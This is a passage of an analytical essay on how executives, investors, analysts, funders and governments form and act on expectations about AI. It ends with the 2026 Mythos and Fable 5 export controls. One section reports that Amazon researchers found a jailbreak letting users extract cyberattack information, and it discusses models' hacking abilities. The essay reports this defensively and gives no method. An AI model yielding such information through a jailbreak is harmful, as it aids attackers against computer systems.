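Thais's criticism of how researchers support their claims has held up better than her view of what AI could do. A bold claim can turn out to be right even if the researcher lacked good evidence for it. In 2024 she thought that language models might have limited practical use because of their faults. Two years later, a third of US workers surveyed by Lazer and colleagues said that AI saved them at least an hour a week. Thais also cited models' poor results on two benchmarks as evidence against claims that they could reason, but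 a badly designed test can make a system look worse as well as better.

### Executives' essays about the future

Executives can reach far more people than a research paper can, and some have written essays about where AI is taking humanity. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares two from autumn 2024: *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Altman's essay is about a thousand words long and reads like a prophecy, while Amodei's is roughly ten times as long and has many more caveats. Barkett argues that both men still claim authority over the future in the same four ways.

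Amodei and Altman both set themselves apart from ordinary hype. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, then predicts that AI will defeat most diseases and double the human lifespan. Altman concedes in one sentence that the story "will not be entirely positive", then returns to the benefits.

Altman and Amodei also present advanced AI as the next stage of a history already in progress. Altman goes from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the "Intelligence Age", and reduces years of disputed research and expensive bets to "deep learning worked". Amodei describes AI as a faster way to reach the democratic values he thinks humanity was already heading towards. If a reader accepts these histories, the decisions of particular companies and investors seem less important, and opposing them seems rather pointless.

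When they admit a risk, they usually explain why it won't change the overall outcome. Altman acknowledges that jobs will change but adds that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. They also make their companies seem necessary while hardly mentioning them, because the future they describe requires someone to build what those companies are building. Neither man discusses competitors, revenue or investors.

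Barkett attributes the resemblance between the essays largely to the position the two men share, since rivals with different cultures have reasons to sound different. A more ordinary explanation is that both men were reassuring investors and regulators. Barkett accepts this as a partial explanation, but thinks such essays also help create the authority their writers already appear to have.

Two essays are a small sample, and these two appeared within weeks of each other. Barkett acknowledges that imitation and shared market pressures may explain some of the resemblance. Comparing the essays with one by an academic who expects just as much from AI but does not run a company would help, because a sincere believer might also write about the Stone Age and admit risks while remaining hopeful. Barkett also did not study whether the essays persuaded readers.

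Barkett dismisses Amodei's caveats as decoration too quickly. Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data. He then guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, though he remains open to a thousand years' worth. The limits appear to have lowered his main estimate. That estimate is still a guess, and the numbers can make it look like a calculation, but it is specific enough for critics to dispute.

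Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), fits only part of this analysis. He again rejects quasi-religious thinking about AI and again calls what is coming "inevitable". He writes that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", without saying in that sentence who will hand it over. But the essay is about dangers, so Barkett could not describe its treatment of risk as a brief concession before the good news. Amodei expects very powerful AI in both essays, and only his emphasis has changed, from benefits to harms.

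Executives may also say less than they believe. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) accuses the company's leaders of speaking more softly in public than their stated worldview warrants. According to So8res, when the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to answering was saying that the chance of things going wrong was not all that high. So8res is a critic choosing examples to support a case, and an evasive answer doesn't reveal what Amodei privately thinks. But a company selling shares has reason to sound confident about its technology's powers and calm about its dangers. If executives act on that incentive, outsiders who assume they always exaggerate would correctly lower their estimates of the benefits but mistakenly lower their estimates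 of the risks too.

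## How funders and market analysts turn expectations into money

Investors usually have to decide whether to put money behind an executive's forecast long before anyone can check it. Jens Beckert, a German economic sociologist, calls the beliefs they act on "fictional expectations". *Imagined Futures* (Beckert, 2011) explains why investors can't do without them.

### Why investors act on stories

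Economists often assume that people have rational expectations, meaning that they use all the information available and make only random errors, which cancel out across a market. Beckert thinks this assumption fails when the future contains real novelty. In 2015 nobody could have calculated the odds that chatbots would be a large business ten years later, because there were no similar cases to calculate from. An investor who waited for a reliable probability would never invest, so she instead pictures a particular future, with a plausible account of how the present leads to it, and acts as if the picture were true.

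A story about a future market is "fictional" here because, like a novel, it has no existing facts that could make it true, not because it is false. Unlike novelists, though, investors present their stories as serious descriptions and revise them when results disappoint.

Financial models still rely on fiction. To value an AI company, for example, someone has to supply a figure for its sales in 2035. Beckert calls such calculations "tranquilizers" because they let people act despite their uncertainty and justify the decision to others.

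An investor doesn't have to believe the story to act on it. If she plans to sell her shares in a year, she needs to predict what buyers will believe then. Stories can also destroy value this way. In 1997 investors took a crisis in Thailand as a sign of trouble across Asia and withdrew money from South Korea, though its economy was in a very different condition. Their withdrawals caused the difficulties they had feared.

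Some forecasters are consistently more accurate than others, which would be impossible if every story about the future were equally fictional. Beckert therefore goes too far in arguing that forecasts of economic growth are necessarily wrong, so it is a mistake to blame them afterwards for being wrong.

### Why backing something is different from predicting it

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies, most of which fail. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 20 start-ups, and each has a 5% chance of returning $40 million and a 95% chance of returning nothing. On average, one succeeds and the fund doubles its money. If each investment counted as a prediction of success, the fund would be wrong 19 times out of 20, even if its managers knew the odds exactly.

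A forecaster has no such reason to favour long shots. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the probability she gave and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. For one of these start-ups, her best forecast is 5%, which would score 0.0475 on average, whereas 50% would score 0.25. The fund's managers may privately agree with her, but they are unlikely to say so in public, because the start-up needs to attract staff, customers and further investors.

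Investors also lose by staying out of something their rivals back. John Maynard Keynes observed that failing along with everyone else hurts a professional investor's reputation less than being unconventional does. Large companies face similar pressure. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that investing too little in AI was a far greater risk for his company than investing too much. A company in that position could rationally spend billions on an outcome it considered unlikely.

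Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) calls the promotion of AGI "deep hype" because the promises are so grand and distant that nobody can check them now, which allows attention and investment to continue for much longer than in ordinary hype. Venture capitalists also gain moral standing when they present their bets as protecting humanity's future.

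The argument fits the word "AGI", which is vague enough for almost any result to count as progress towards it. It fits AI companies' interim promises less well, because people can check whether a model writes working software or proves a theorem. Belsunces Gonçalves analyses statements by AGI's promoters but gives no data on what investors earned, so the paper cannot show whether their investments were unreasonable.

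### Firms that sell expectations

Organisations can also buy expectations from industry analysts, research firms that tell clients which technologies are coming and which suppliers to consider. In *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, Pollock and Williams describe a $6 billion industry of several hundred firms, led by the American company Gartner. Gartner's best-known product is the hype cycle curve.

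Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, call market analysis firms "promissory organisations" because they make their own predictions and judge suppliers' promises. The innovation scholars Konrad and Alvial-Palavicino call analysts "hype creators", as opposed to the "innovation creators" who build the technology. A chip designer who promises too much may still have to deliver the chip, while an analyst who praised it can move on to the next report. But the label is slightly unfair, since clients pay analysts partly to criticise suppliers' claims.

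One of the two researchers spent almost a year watching an English council choose software for managing its dealings with the public. The staff liked a young supplier that the researchers call NewVendor. An IT manager asked Gartner about it, but neither the British analyst nor his American colleagues had heard of the company. Gartner advised that the proposal was not necessarily in the council's best interests. NewVendor replied that Gartner had no category for the kind of system it sold. Another Gartner analyst then met the company, was impressed, and told the council not to give too much weight to the company's obscurity, but the council still dropped NewVendor.

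Pollock and Williams conclude that analysts can decide who gets into a market by defining its categories. The case supports this, although some council staff had become highly sceptical of NewVendor by then and might have blocked it even without Gartner's help.

Analysts seem to face few consequences for their mistakes. At a conference attended by more than 200 people, a Gartner analyst went through his old slides and asked the audience to judge his predictions. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. Ten years after the prediction, very few people raised their hands to say it had come true. He had also expected Western Governors University, an online university founded by a group of US states, to have a dramatic impact. The audience laughed at the name, and he replied that it had at least shaken up other universities. Pollock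 and Williams say that such predictions had only temporary effects and that Gartner neither built on nor defended them.

They also concluded too early that Western Governors University had largely failed. It later grew to well over 100,000 students. The analyst was badly wrong about dates but closer to right about direction. His error about dates would still have hurt a college that bought distance-learning systems in 1999 because of his forecast.

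### What the largest companies have committed

In July 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) put big technology companies' expected spending for the year at $745 billion. By October, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

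The companies have committed to spend far more in later years. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future commitments by these four companies and Oracle. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of the total. The Chinese technology site IT Home divides the total into $1.3 trillion for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Meta has committed over $800 billion, almost half of it for data-centre leases that have not yet begun, some with payments spread over 30 years.

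These figures include items unrelated to AI data centres, such as content licences and Meta's consumer gadgets, and leave out existing leases and debts. 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元* relays an earlier Bloomberg count of nearly $2.4 trillion in July. That count did not cover Oracle, so subtracting it from the later total would exaggerate the growth. Alphabet's commitments did rise from $902 billion to more than $1 trillion in the three months between the two counts.

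A signed lease is better evidence of what a company believes than an essay about the future, because the company loses money if it is wrong. But that belief is about demand for computing. A 30-year lease could pay off if businesses slowly adopt AI systems much like today's, and it could lose money if AI becomes extremely capable but needs far less computing than expected.

The spending has also made the companies more dependent on one another's forecasts. Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in the world, now have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash running and expanding their businesses than those businesses bring in. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative earlier, and the company expects it to be positive again by 2028. It plans to limit its early costs with loans from suppliers and advance payments from customers. These arrangements work only while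 the suppliers and customers also expect AI sales to keep growing, so a single sales figure can affect many companies at once.

### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

AI companies such as OpenAI usually report annualised revenue, which projects sales from a recent period over a full year. A company that sold $4 billion of services last month would have annualised revenue of $48 billion.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times put it at close to $50 billion, and Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributed the gap to accounting methods. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share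 of certain partner sales, so if its share of that $100 were $40, it would record $40. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. According to Mills's sources, the $70 billion figure came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method so that investors could compare the two companies.

It is less clear who made the attempt. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) collects several accounts. Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated the figure to investors, the Financial Times attributed it to OpenAI's investors, and The Information traced it to one investor's estimate. The investor made that estimate after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said annualised revenue had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

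Her statement suggests another way the error could have arisen. News outlets had reported annualised revenue of more than $40 billion for mid-August, but that figure included sales through Microsoft for which OpenAI had stopped receiving revenue around April. Adding 70% to $40 billion gives $68 billion, while adding it to $30 billion gives $51 billion. An investor who applied the correct growth rate to the wrong starting figure would therefore have got nearly $70 billion without restating any partner sales.

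The lower figure affected share prices immediately. Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI's $20bn?* (2026) reports that it helped push the technology-heavy US Nasdaq index down 1.25% on 8 October. Shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell about 3% and those in Oracle more than 5.5%, according to 鲍 in *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*. Share futures rebounded the next day. Bloomberg then reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect annualised revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, a number that another report had given for September. At the end of November, The Wall Street Journal still put the figure at about $50 billion, though OpenAI said it was growing rapidly.

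### What market prices reveal about belief in advanced AI

Investors sold on 8 October because they thought customers were paying OpenAI less than they had previously believed, although no AI system had become less capable. A share price depends on the profits investors expect a company to make, and AI capability is only one influence on those profits. Competition could make even very capable AI so cheap that customers get nearly all the benefit, and a company with few rivals could make large profits from fairly modest systems.

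A share price also doesn't show how likely investors think each outcome is. If we ignore interest, a company could be worth $1 trillion because investors are sure it will be worth that much, or because they see a 10% chance of $10 trillion and a 90% chance of nothing. Estimates for a single company can also differ widely. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, some observers expected a valuation of up to $2 trillion, while the research firm New Constructs valued it at about $150 billion. By the end of November, the market valued the company at $1 trillion.

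The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation, may be a better guide to whether investors expect AI to transform the whole economy. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Both beliefs should push up real rates, because borrowers must offer more interest to attract savings.

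A standard formula in economics makes the size of the effect clearer:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% a year implies a real interest rate of 3%. The 17.1% growth implied by Anthropic staff's answers would mean a rate of about 18%. Real rates in the 2026 bond markets were far lower.

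So investors as a group are not acting as if such growth were near. Many may never have considered the possibility, and someone who expects a catastrophe gains little from a bet that pays out afterwards. Some beliefs about AI also pull rates down. Workers who fear for their jobs may save more, and if the gains go to a few owners, most savers have no reason to expect to be rich. Low rates are therefore decent evidence about what bondholders expect for their own incomes, but much weaker evidence about how capable AI will become.

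### Philanthropic funders

Like investors, charitable funders of AI safety spend money based on a future they can't calculate, but they have no shares to sell if others come to agree with them. Investors can at least learn from the market that they were wrong, whereas a funder's successes can look like false alarms, as when people heed a warning and the harm never happens.

Some philanthropists have deliberately borrowed the venture capitalist's approach. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025, described its method in 2016 as "hits-based giving". It was willing to let many grants fail if a few did enormous good. A grant for work against an AI catastrophe therefore doesn't show that the funder thinks the catastrophe is likely, just as a venture investment doesn't show that the investor thinks the company will probably succeed.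 A funder who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% could still think the grant was the best use of the money.

Philanthropists also pay people to test their expectations. In September 2022 the Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its probabilities for several questions about AI. It put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% if AGI arrived by 2070, and offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its estimates. The contest ended when FTX collapsed that November. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest the following year. It has also funded the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP.

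This is unusually open for a funder, since few investors publish their probabilities and invite strangers to attack them. But the funder also judges the essay contest, and ambitious entrants will write what they think the judges might accept. Donors can also have financial interests, and both FTX and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, invested early in Anthropic. Dated forecasts are a better check than essays because a funder can't easily argue with the result once the date has passed.

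### A toy example of a forecast that changes the outcome

A forecast is harder to score against the result when it has influenced investment. As an invented example, suppose a technology would arrive in 10 years without special attention, but the public expects it in 5. If each year of that 5-year gap attracts enough investment to bring the arrival forward by 0.3 years, the technology arrives 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 years sooner, after 8.5 years. The forecast is then wrong by 3.5 years, but it would have been wrong by 5 without the investment it attracted.

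If the public expects arrival in F years, the technology arrives after 10 − 0.3 × (10 − F) years. Different expectations therefore produce different outcomes:

| Public expectation | Time saved by investment | Actual arrival | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.5 years | 8.5 years | 3.5 years too early |
| 8.5 years | 0.45 years | 9.55 years | 1.05 years too early |
| 10 years | none | 10 years | none |

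Forecasters are unbiased if their errors average out to zero. In this example, whether an expert's forecast is unbiased depends on who hears it. If she knows that the public expects the technology in 5 years, she should privately forecast 8.5 years, and she will be right. If she publishes that forecast and everyone believes it, some of the investment never comes and the technology takes 9.55 years, so her forecast is about a year too early.

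The feedback also distorts everyone else's scores. A sceptic who predicted 10 years correctly judged the technology's difficulty, but she looks too pessimistic when it arrives after 8.5. The public's forecast was 5 years too early for the technology's natural pace, yet its measured error is only 3.5 years.

In this example, only a forecast of 10 years stays correct when everyone believes it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that, under fairly general conditions, at least one such forecast exists even when people react to what forecasters publish. There can be more than one. If investors put in money only when they expect arrival within 6 years, and that money shortens the wait from 10 years to 5, then forecasts of 5 and 10 years are both correct once the public believes them. The usual real example of a forecast that helped to fulfil itself is Moore's law,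 the 1960s prediction that computer chips would keep growing rapidly in complexity, because chip makers planned their research around it. Pollock and Williams warn against concluding that any prediction will come true if enough people believe it. Chip makers could not have kept shrinking their components if physics had not allowed it.

Nobody knows the real equivalent of the 0.3 for AI. If progress depends mostly on better algorithms, as Kaplan's account of Claude suggests, spending on data centres may save less time than the size of the commitments implies, although researchers also need computing to find those algorithms. The effect could even be negative if an expectation of very early arrival frightened governments into restricting the technology. That could be an example of what MacKenzie calls "counter-performativity", in which people's use of a theory makes the world less like it.

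The problem is much smaller for an anonymous survey answer, which has almost no effect on investment, than for a forecast from the head of a company raising billions. Forecasters can reduce it by stating their assumptions about investment. In the toy example, one forecaster could say "10 years at the present level of spending" and another "8.5 years if public enthusiasm brings in more", and both would be right.

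## How governments adopt and act on expectations

Governments, like investors, spend money based on forecasts that nobody can yet check, but they can also make rules based on them. An official who thinks the next AI model will help hackers can restrict it for everyone, including people who think the danger is small. She usually can't test the claim, because companies hold most of the evidence about their newest models and few civil servants are trained to interpret it.

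### Where officials get their expectations

Officials rely mainly on advisers, company briefings, the announcements of rival states and reports they have commissioned.

Advisers often come from the industry they advise on, because few people outside it know it well. David Sacks was a venture capitalist before he became the White House's AI and crypto czar. In July 2025, when the administration published its AI Action Plan, CIO Dive quoted him describing a "global competition" in AI that he wanted the US to win. Company briefings let officials see a system before the public does, but the company chooses what to show them. A rival state's announcement is hard to verify and seems dangerous to ignore. Researchers at home can also use it to ask their own government for money, arguing that the rival might succeed. Commissioned reports set out their reasoning, though ministers choose who writes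 them. France based its 2018 AI strategy on a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament for President Macron's party.

These sources also rely on one another. An adviser may repeat what a company told her, and a commissioned report may cite a rival state's plan. When an official hears the same forecast from four sources, all of them could be repeating one person's guess.

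Public commentary adds to this. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, analysed 31 texts by prominent technology commentators, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. Thirteen were by enthusiasts and ten by people who feared disaster. Like Altman's and Amodei's essays, such commentary often plays down AI developers' decisions. The researchers argue that this leaves less room for democratic control. This is plausible, but they chose the texts by hand and did not study whether the texts persuaded any official. They also support their argument with technical limits, such as the fact that chatbots stop learning after training, but an official can't judge from that how much a trained model can do.

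### How a national strategy selects a future

National AI strategies show how governments use these expectations. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) compared 14 documents from China, the US, France and Germany, nearly all published between 2017 and 2020, and found much the same argument in all four countries.

The strategies first present AI as a historical force. Some call it a break with everything that came before, and others the next step after earlier industrial revolutions. Macron said the revolution was already happening, not 50 or 60 years away. Next, the strategies tie AI to national survival. A German strategy warned that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow", and the US Department of Defense linked failure to adopt AI to a decline in American living standards. Finally, the strategies describe the future as uncertain, full of hopes and dangers,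 and therefore in need of leadership.

Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the last step fits badly with the others. If AI is unstoppable, it is hard to see what leaders can decide. The strategies can be defended on this point, because a French president cannot stop AI development but can affect how much of it happens in France. The combination is still politically convenient, because inevitability discourages opposition and uncertainty gives the government a reason to take charge.

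The four governments all expected AI to transform society, but they responded with very different policies. Germany emphasised manufacturing and ethical principles, while France chose health, transport and the environment. The Trump administration promised to remove barriers to private companies. China's plan described systems that would detect "psychological changes" in groups of people and help keep society stable.

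The strategies then backed these visions with money and targets. France announced €1.5 billion in 2018 and Germany €3 billion, and China aimed for a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Once laboratories and companies depend on such a programme, it becomes hard to cancel, and the politicians who announced it have to produce results. Bareis and Katzenbach call this a possible "lock-in", and it follows van Lente's promise-requirement cycle, with a government making the promise.

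Bareis and Katzenbach's evidence shows how governments argued in their AI strategies, but not that the money produced the futures they described. France and Germany funded AI generously by European standards, yet the strongest models of 2026 come from American companies, followed by Chinese ones. Bareis and Katzenbach also criticize governments for adding to the hype about AI instead of assessing it soberly. But the strategies' central forecast, that AI would matter a great deal, has held up well, though they were less accurate about which kind of AI would matter and who would build it.

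### The Fifth Generation race

Governments made similar commitments in the 1980s, long enough ago that their results can be judged. In October 1981, Japanese planners told foreign guests at a conference in Tokyo about computers that would hold conversations, translate languages and interpret pictures. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project the following year.

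After Britain sent a delegation to Tokyo, its government asked a committee led by John Alvey of British Telecom how to respond, and the Alvey programme began in 1983. British AI research had been out of favour since the critical Lighthill report of 1973, so the programme funded it under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". In the US, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA already wanted to expand its work on computing, and the Japanese project gave DARPA's leaders a persuasive argument for Congress. The agency's Strategic Computing Initiative also began in 1983.

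| | Fifth Generation (Japan, 1982–1992) | Alvey (Britain, 1983–1988) | Strategic Computing (US, 1983–1993) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | The next computers would reason with knowledge, and Japan could lead in building them | British firms would fall behind unless they did research together and with universities | Machine intelligence would bring military and economic advantages that Japan might otherwise take |
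| Cost | About $400 million | £350 million, including £200 million from the government | About $1 billion |
| Result | Fast computers for logic programs, which few customers wanted, and a generation of trained researchers | Closer research partnerships, but little improvement in the industry's competitive position | Progress in parallel computing, speech and vision, but few of the planned military systems entered use |

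The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum helped raise expectations in more than one country. He was a leading developer of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. *Artificial intelligence* (Hirsch-Kreinsen, 2023) describes a 1980 lecture in which he stressed the huge economic importance of expert systems to German computer scientists. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book warning Americans about the Japanese project. He knew the technology well, but he had also co-founded companies that sold it.

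Germany's research ministry also responded to the Japanese project. Businesses adopted expert systems very slowly, and by the end of the decade officials and companies were disappointed. Private funding for the new AI institutes shrank, and many companies cut their AI research. But one German scientist wrote in 1994 that the boom had left a research structure unequalled in Europe. German researchers later worked on neural networks, the approach behind today's AI.

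A claim that a country is losing a technological race contains a forecast about the technology and another about the rival. In the 1980s, the forecast about the technology was broadly right but decades early. AI systems now converse, translate and interpret pictures, though they learn to do so from data rather than from the hand-written rules that Japan's planners had in mind. The forecast about the rival was wrong, since Japan did not come to dominate computing. Britain and the US still gained something from their programmes, because research can be useful even when the reason for funding it is mistaken. Officials who accept today's claims about a race with China should check both forecasts, because evidence that AI is powerful supports only the one about the technology.

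### From safety to security

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order titled *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Britain held an AI Safety Summit the next month.

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. In February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US dropped "safety" from the name of its institute. In July, Trump said it would be US policy "to do whatever it takes to lead the world" in AI.

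Officials began to talk more about what foreign rivals and criminals might do with AI, and less about what a model or its developer might do by mistake. This change in language doesn't mean that they came to expect less of AI, because a government that wants to win a race to develop a technology must think the technology is powerful.

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), follows this pattern. It refers to "global AI dominance" and does not contain the word "safety". It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted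 partners. The order says it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

PPC Land noted that the new scheme closely resembled the Biden requirement that Trump had revoked, except that it was voluntary. The administration was trying to respond to a danger without giving up its opposition to regulation. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House said in a social media post that it was not overseeing AI models and that doing so would be "government overreach".

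The order rests on the expectation that new models will be very good at breaking into computers. Anthropic supplied much of the evidence. In April 2026, it announced that its Mythos model was too capable at hacking for general release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the order to that announcement.

Such a warning also advertises the company's product, but this one was at least partly true. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The order's classified test could eventually give officials their own source of evidence.

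### Two models withdrawn and restored

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of the same kind of model with more safeguards, to the general public on 9 June. Three days later the government forced it off the market, along with Mythos 5.

The warning came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak that let users get information they could use in a cyberattack and had told Anthropic about it. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. The Decoder relays reports that executives from other technology companies also raised concerns. Politico's source said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, which would mean that officials had sought the warning. Fortune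 (2026) could not establish whether the government had asked.

On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called Dario Amodei, and his department imposed export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the US. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

A ban could cost Amazon money because it had invested in Anthropic, but it could also benefit Amazon, which developed competing models. Amazon probably knew more about the flaw than any official did, but that did not settle whether the flaw justified a ban. The answer depended on how much Fable helped attackers beyond what other models could.

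Outside experts thought the danger was small. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes an open letter in which cybersecurity specialists told the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, had read Amazon's report and called the government's response disproportionate. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she says that the researchers had found software flaws by asking questions that defenders would also ask. Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in hearing that the danger was small. But her objection still matters, because a model that explains a flaw to a defender can also explain it to an attacker, and officials' views of the danger therefore depend partly on who they expect to ask.

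A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests. If so, it did not rely on Amazon's word alone, but it has not published results that would let outsiders judge its decision. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, doubted that the government was ready to make such a decision. PYMNTS quotes him as saying that officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed. Khan worked for a rival administration, but his criticism is consistent with how quickly the government acted, as the order came only a day after Jassy's call.

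In late June, the government let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Fortune (2026) reports. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick's notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risks of exported products reaching people who are not supposed to have them. The notice therefore framed the decision around who might obtain the models, whereas Amazon had warned about what Fable would tell its users.

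The ban also affected companies it did not name. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had approved a wider launch. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the matter told Axios. A voluntary scheme had become nearly compulsory because companies expected the government to punish those that refused.

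The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that strongly opposes Trump, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. It still accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its main complaint is that no public rule limits how the president uses this power.

### The framework that nobody can read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline but did not publish it. On 7 August a nonprofit, Protect Democracy, requested the text and related records under the Freedom of Information Act. It later sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the nonprofit narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including documents showing the framework's legal basis and the identity of the "trusted partners".

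On 30 October the government refused to release any records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the official list of withheld material, which covers 30 records totalling 60 pages. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and internal deliberations, and said that no part of any record could be released separately.

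Some secrecy is reasonable. Publishing a test of whether a model can break into a particular kind of system could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass a test they had seen. These are weaker reasons for withholding the names of the partners or the government's legal authority. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders do not even know which models the framework covers. Without knowing the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether officials expect dangerous hacking abilities in the next few models or think current models already have them. Researchers also can't check later whether that expectation was right.

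### Surveys of officials

Surveys might show what officials privately believe, but few exist and they rarely ask for forecasts. In a survey of 938 people working in British education, health, social work and emergency services, published in 2024, Jonathan Bright and colleagues found that 45% knew of generative AI being used in their area of work and 22% used it themselves. The survey measured awareness and use among people such as teachers and nurses, who don't set policy on AI.

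Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in the US in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The policymakers expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, but also to bring innovation. Many felt they didn't know enough about AI to make decisions about it. A majority supported government oversight, and support among Republicans grew from a minority in 2022 to a majority in 2023. Either experience with ChatGPT or the news coverage may have changed their minds.

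Neither survey included the people who decide whether a frontier model goes on sale. At most a few dozen officials took part in the decisions of June 2026, too few for an ordinary survey, and they would have good reason not to answer candidly. Claims about what "governments believe" about AI therefore rest almost entirely on public statements, which officials write for voters, companies and rival states.

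### A less interested source

The governments at the 2023 summit in Britain also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, chairs it. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, in January 2025, and 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations. The second edition, published in February 2026, groups risks into misuse, such as cyberattacks; malfunctions, including loss of control; and effects on society as a whole, such as mass unemployment.

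The report gives officials a source of information that isn't meant to sell them a model or win funding for a national programme. It also records where experts disagree, which companies have little reason to do in their briefings. But the contributors have their own interests. Bengio has warned publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, and in 2025 he launched a nonprofit to develop safer systems. Someone who thinks such fears are exaggerated could reasonably suspect that his views influence which risks get attention. Because the report is about risk, an official who read nothing else would learn much more about AI's possible harms than its possible benefits.

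Other critics worry that such reviews encourage officials to wait too long. In 2025 Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI can favour inaction, partly because companies control much of the evidence. That control also limits the report, which depends heavily on what developers disclose.

The report has also struggled to keep up with new models. After the first edition was written, OpenAI announced much better results from a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about them. The team began publishing shorter updates that autumn because a yearly report was too slow. The second edition came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so officials deciding what to do about that model again had to rely on the companies and on whatever tests they could run themselves.

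## How the press and the public come to expect what they do

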